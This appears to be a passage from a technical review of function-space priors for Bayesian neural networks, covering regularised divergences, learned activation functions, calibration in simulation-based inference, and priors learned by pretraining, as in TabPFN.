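*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the problem by using the same network for the prior and the posterior. The divergence between the function distributions is then no larger than the divergence between the weight distributions, which is finite for ordinary choices. It can be much smaller, since two weight distributions that differ only in the order of the hidden units can be far apart but produce the same distribution over functions. But Cinquin and Bamler object that this solution again requires a weight prior, so we still have to decide how to choose one.

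### A regularised divergence

Cinquin and Bamler keep the Gaussian process prior but change the penalty to a regularised KL divergence with a parameter γ > 0. They first replace the network with a linear approximation around its average weights, which makes q a Gaussian process too. When estimated from M inputs, the regularised divergence equals the ordinary KL divergence after adding independent noise of variance γM to every function value under both distributions. The divergence is finite because, with this noise, neither distribution is confined to a lower-dimensional surface.

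In the one-dimensional example, the ordinary divergence is infinite when s = 0. Adding noise with variance γ = 0.01 to both distributions gives a divergence of 1.8, and γ = 0.000001 gives 6.4. The choice of γ therefore affects how strongly the method penalises a network for being unable to vary in some direction. As γ goes to zero, the regularised divergence approaches the ordinary one, so in this example it grows without bound.

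On toy data, the fitted functions took on the smoothness or periodicity of the chosen Gaussian process. The uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of other Bayesian networks, including ones with ordinary weight priors. This is a good result for the method, but it would be strong evidence against ordinary weight priors only if they had done clearly worse.

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel assigns zero total probability to the functions that a given finite network can compute. No weight prior can therefore make the network's function prior equal to the target, and the regularised objective does not follow from Bayes' rule in the way that ordinary variational inference does. Using the target prior exactly would require the Gaussian process itself, but a network needs less computation on large datasets.

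### Learning the activation as well

Learning the activation function can also bring a network's prior closer to its target. In *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) use a network with one wide hidden layer. Its prior is close to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on a few variances and the activation φ. With a fixed φ, adjusting the variances can produce only a narrow range of kernels, so they learn φ too, for instance as a tiny network with five hidden units or as a sum of sine and cosine waves.

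Both priors are approximately Gaussian, so a formula gives the distance between them and no helper network is necessary. For single outputs with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the squared distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

and a similar formula covers several outputs at once. Learning the activation alone did not give a good match, but learning it together with the variances was much better than learning the variances alone.

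A closer prior did not always lead to a closer posterior. In Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, a one-dimensional regression task compares this method with three versions of Tran and colleagues' method. The Wasserstein distance to the true Gaussian process was:

| Method | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tran and colleagues, Gaussian weights | 7.49 | 6.59 |
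| Tran and colleagues, hierarchical prior | 8.14 | 5.61 |
| Tran and colleagues, flexible non-Gaussian weights | 7.76 | 6.81 |
| Learned activation | 7.02 | 10.76 |

The network with the learned activation had the closest prior but the most distant posterior. Its posterior was also the worst on the other ten measures, although the accompanying text describes the results as equal or better. The sampler may have failed to explore the posterior properly. Or the priors may be similar for typical functions but differ for the rare ones that fit the data, a problem that can also arise with the Gaussian-process limit.

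The method did much better on a classification task with two inputs. The network's predictions differed from those of the target Gaussian process by 0.03 on average. For tanh networks with fixed Gaussian priors, the average difference was 0.22 when every weight had variance 1 and 0.14 when the variance was scaled by the layer's width. These figures only measure agreement with a chosen Gaussian process, so they don't show that the fixed priors are worse, only that they encode different assumptions.

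A network prior can match the covariances of a Gaussian process and still differ from it in other ways. In *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, Linhard and Filippone (2026) fit only the mean and second moments of the network's function values to those of a Gaussian process. These matched well on a toy problem, but functions drawn from the network still differed in smoothness from those drawn from the Gaussian process.

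Their method also makes about half of the weights deterministic, so training finds a single value for each instead of a distribution. On eight small datasets, it performed about as well as a network in which every weight was random. Choosing the deterministic weights at random gave similar results. This suggests that quite different weight priors can lead to similar predictions, but the experiments didn't include a comparison to an untuned Gaussian, so they don't show how much the matching helped.

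### Calibration before any data

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) tests the default prior against a more definite requirement, calibration. Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters, such as an infection rate, into artificial data. A neural network can learn from many simulations to estimate which parameter values are plausible given the data. The network is calibrated if, for example, its 90% regions contain the true parameters 90% of the time. Overconfident regions could lead scientists to reject a correct theory.

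Before training on any simulations, a network can give a calibrated answer by returning the scientist's prior distribution for the parameters. Delaunoy therefore uses a Gaussian process whose mean is this distribution, and tunes the prior on the weights to match that process. Networks drawn from the tuned prior differ, but their average is close to the scientist's prior.

Delaunoy compared this tuned prior with untuned normal priors of several widths, on a benchmark that infers two parameters from eight numbers. The tuned prior was almost perfectly calibrated, and none of the untuned ones were. Because the tuned prior also gave every weight an independent normal distribution, the poor calibration came from the settings of the untuned distributions, not their shape.

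The default clearly fails here, but only to a limited extent. A network that ignores the data and always returns the scientist's prior is perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative. After training, a normal prior with a carefully chosen standard deviation came close to the tuned prior on the same benchmark, though a badly chosen standard deviation led to poor calibration or prevented learning.

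With the tuned prior, Bayesian networks gave conservative or only slightly overconfident results on four benchmarks, even with about ten simulations. But they could need a few orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to give equally informative results.

Lowering the temperature to 0.01 reduced this drawback but also made the predictions less cautious. In a cosmological application with 1,800 training simulations, Delaunoy needed a temperature below 1 to get reasonable predictions. Choosing the prior in function space therefore did not remove the need for a cold posterior. But Delaunoy used mean-field variational inference, and that approximation may be part of the reason.

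### Learning a prior from other tasks

Data from other tasks can also determine the prior. In *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues train a network on a large source dataset, fit a Gaussian to the plausible weights around the solution, and widen it for use as the prior on a new task. This prior is still Gaussian, but it includes correlations between weights and is centred on weights that already compute useful features. An isotropic Gaussian centred on zero would almost never produce such weights. The learned prior gave better results than standard pretraining on several image tasks, but the improvement depends on having a related source dataset.

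Pretraining on artificial data is a more direct test of whether random networks resemble real problems. TabPFN (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is a transformer that makes predictions for tables of data. It was trained on millions of artificial datasets, each from a different randomly generated process. For each dataset, it received some labelled rows and had to predict the labels of others.

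This procedure trains the network to approximate Bayesian inference. The average loss is lowest when the network predicts how often each label y occurs across all the artificial datasets that contain the same labelled rows D and the same new row x. That frequency equals p(y | x, D) under the process that generates the datasets. The process is therefore the prior, and nobody has to write down its density or sample a posterior over weights.

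TabPFN outperformed earlier methods, including well-tuned decision-tree models, on real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, so its prior must have a lot in common with real tables. The prior generates data using small neural networks with random weights, but also random causal graphs, decision trees and steps that turn numbers into categories. The result shows that a carefully designed mixture of random functions can be an excellent prior, but not that an isotropic Gaussian on the weights of one large network would work as well.

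Bloem (2025) relies more heavily on random networks in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*. He passes random data through randomly initialised networks and pretrains a sequence model on the output. The model then predicted some real data better than chance without training on any, and its predictions improved with scale. Further training on real data also converged faster and generalised better than training from scratch.

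This pretraining helped, which suggests that the output of random networks shares some structure with real data. The shared structure may be quite general, such as repeated patterns that a model can learn to copy from earlier in a sequence. A prior can contain enough structure for a model to learn this copying and still give little probability to the functions that solve a particular task.
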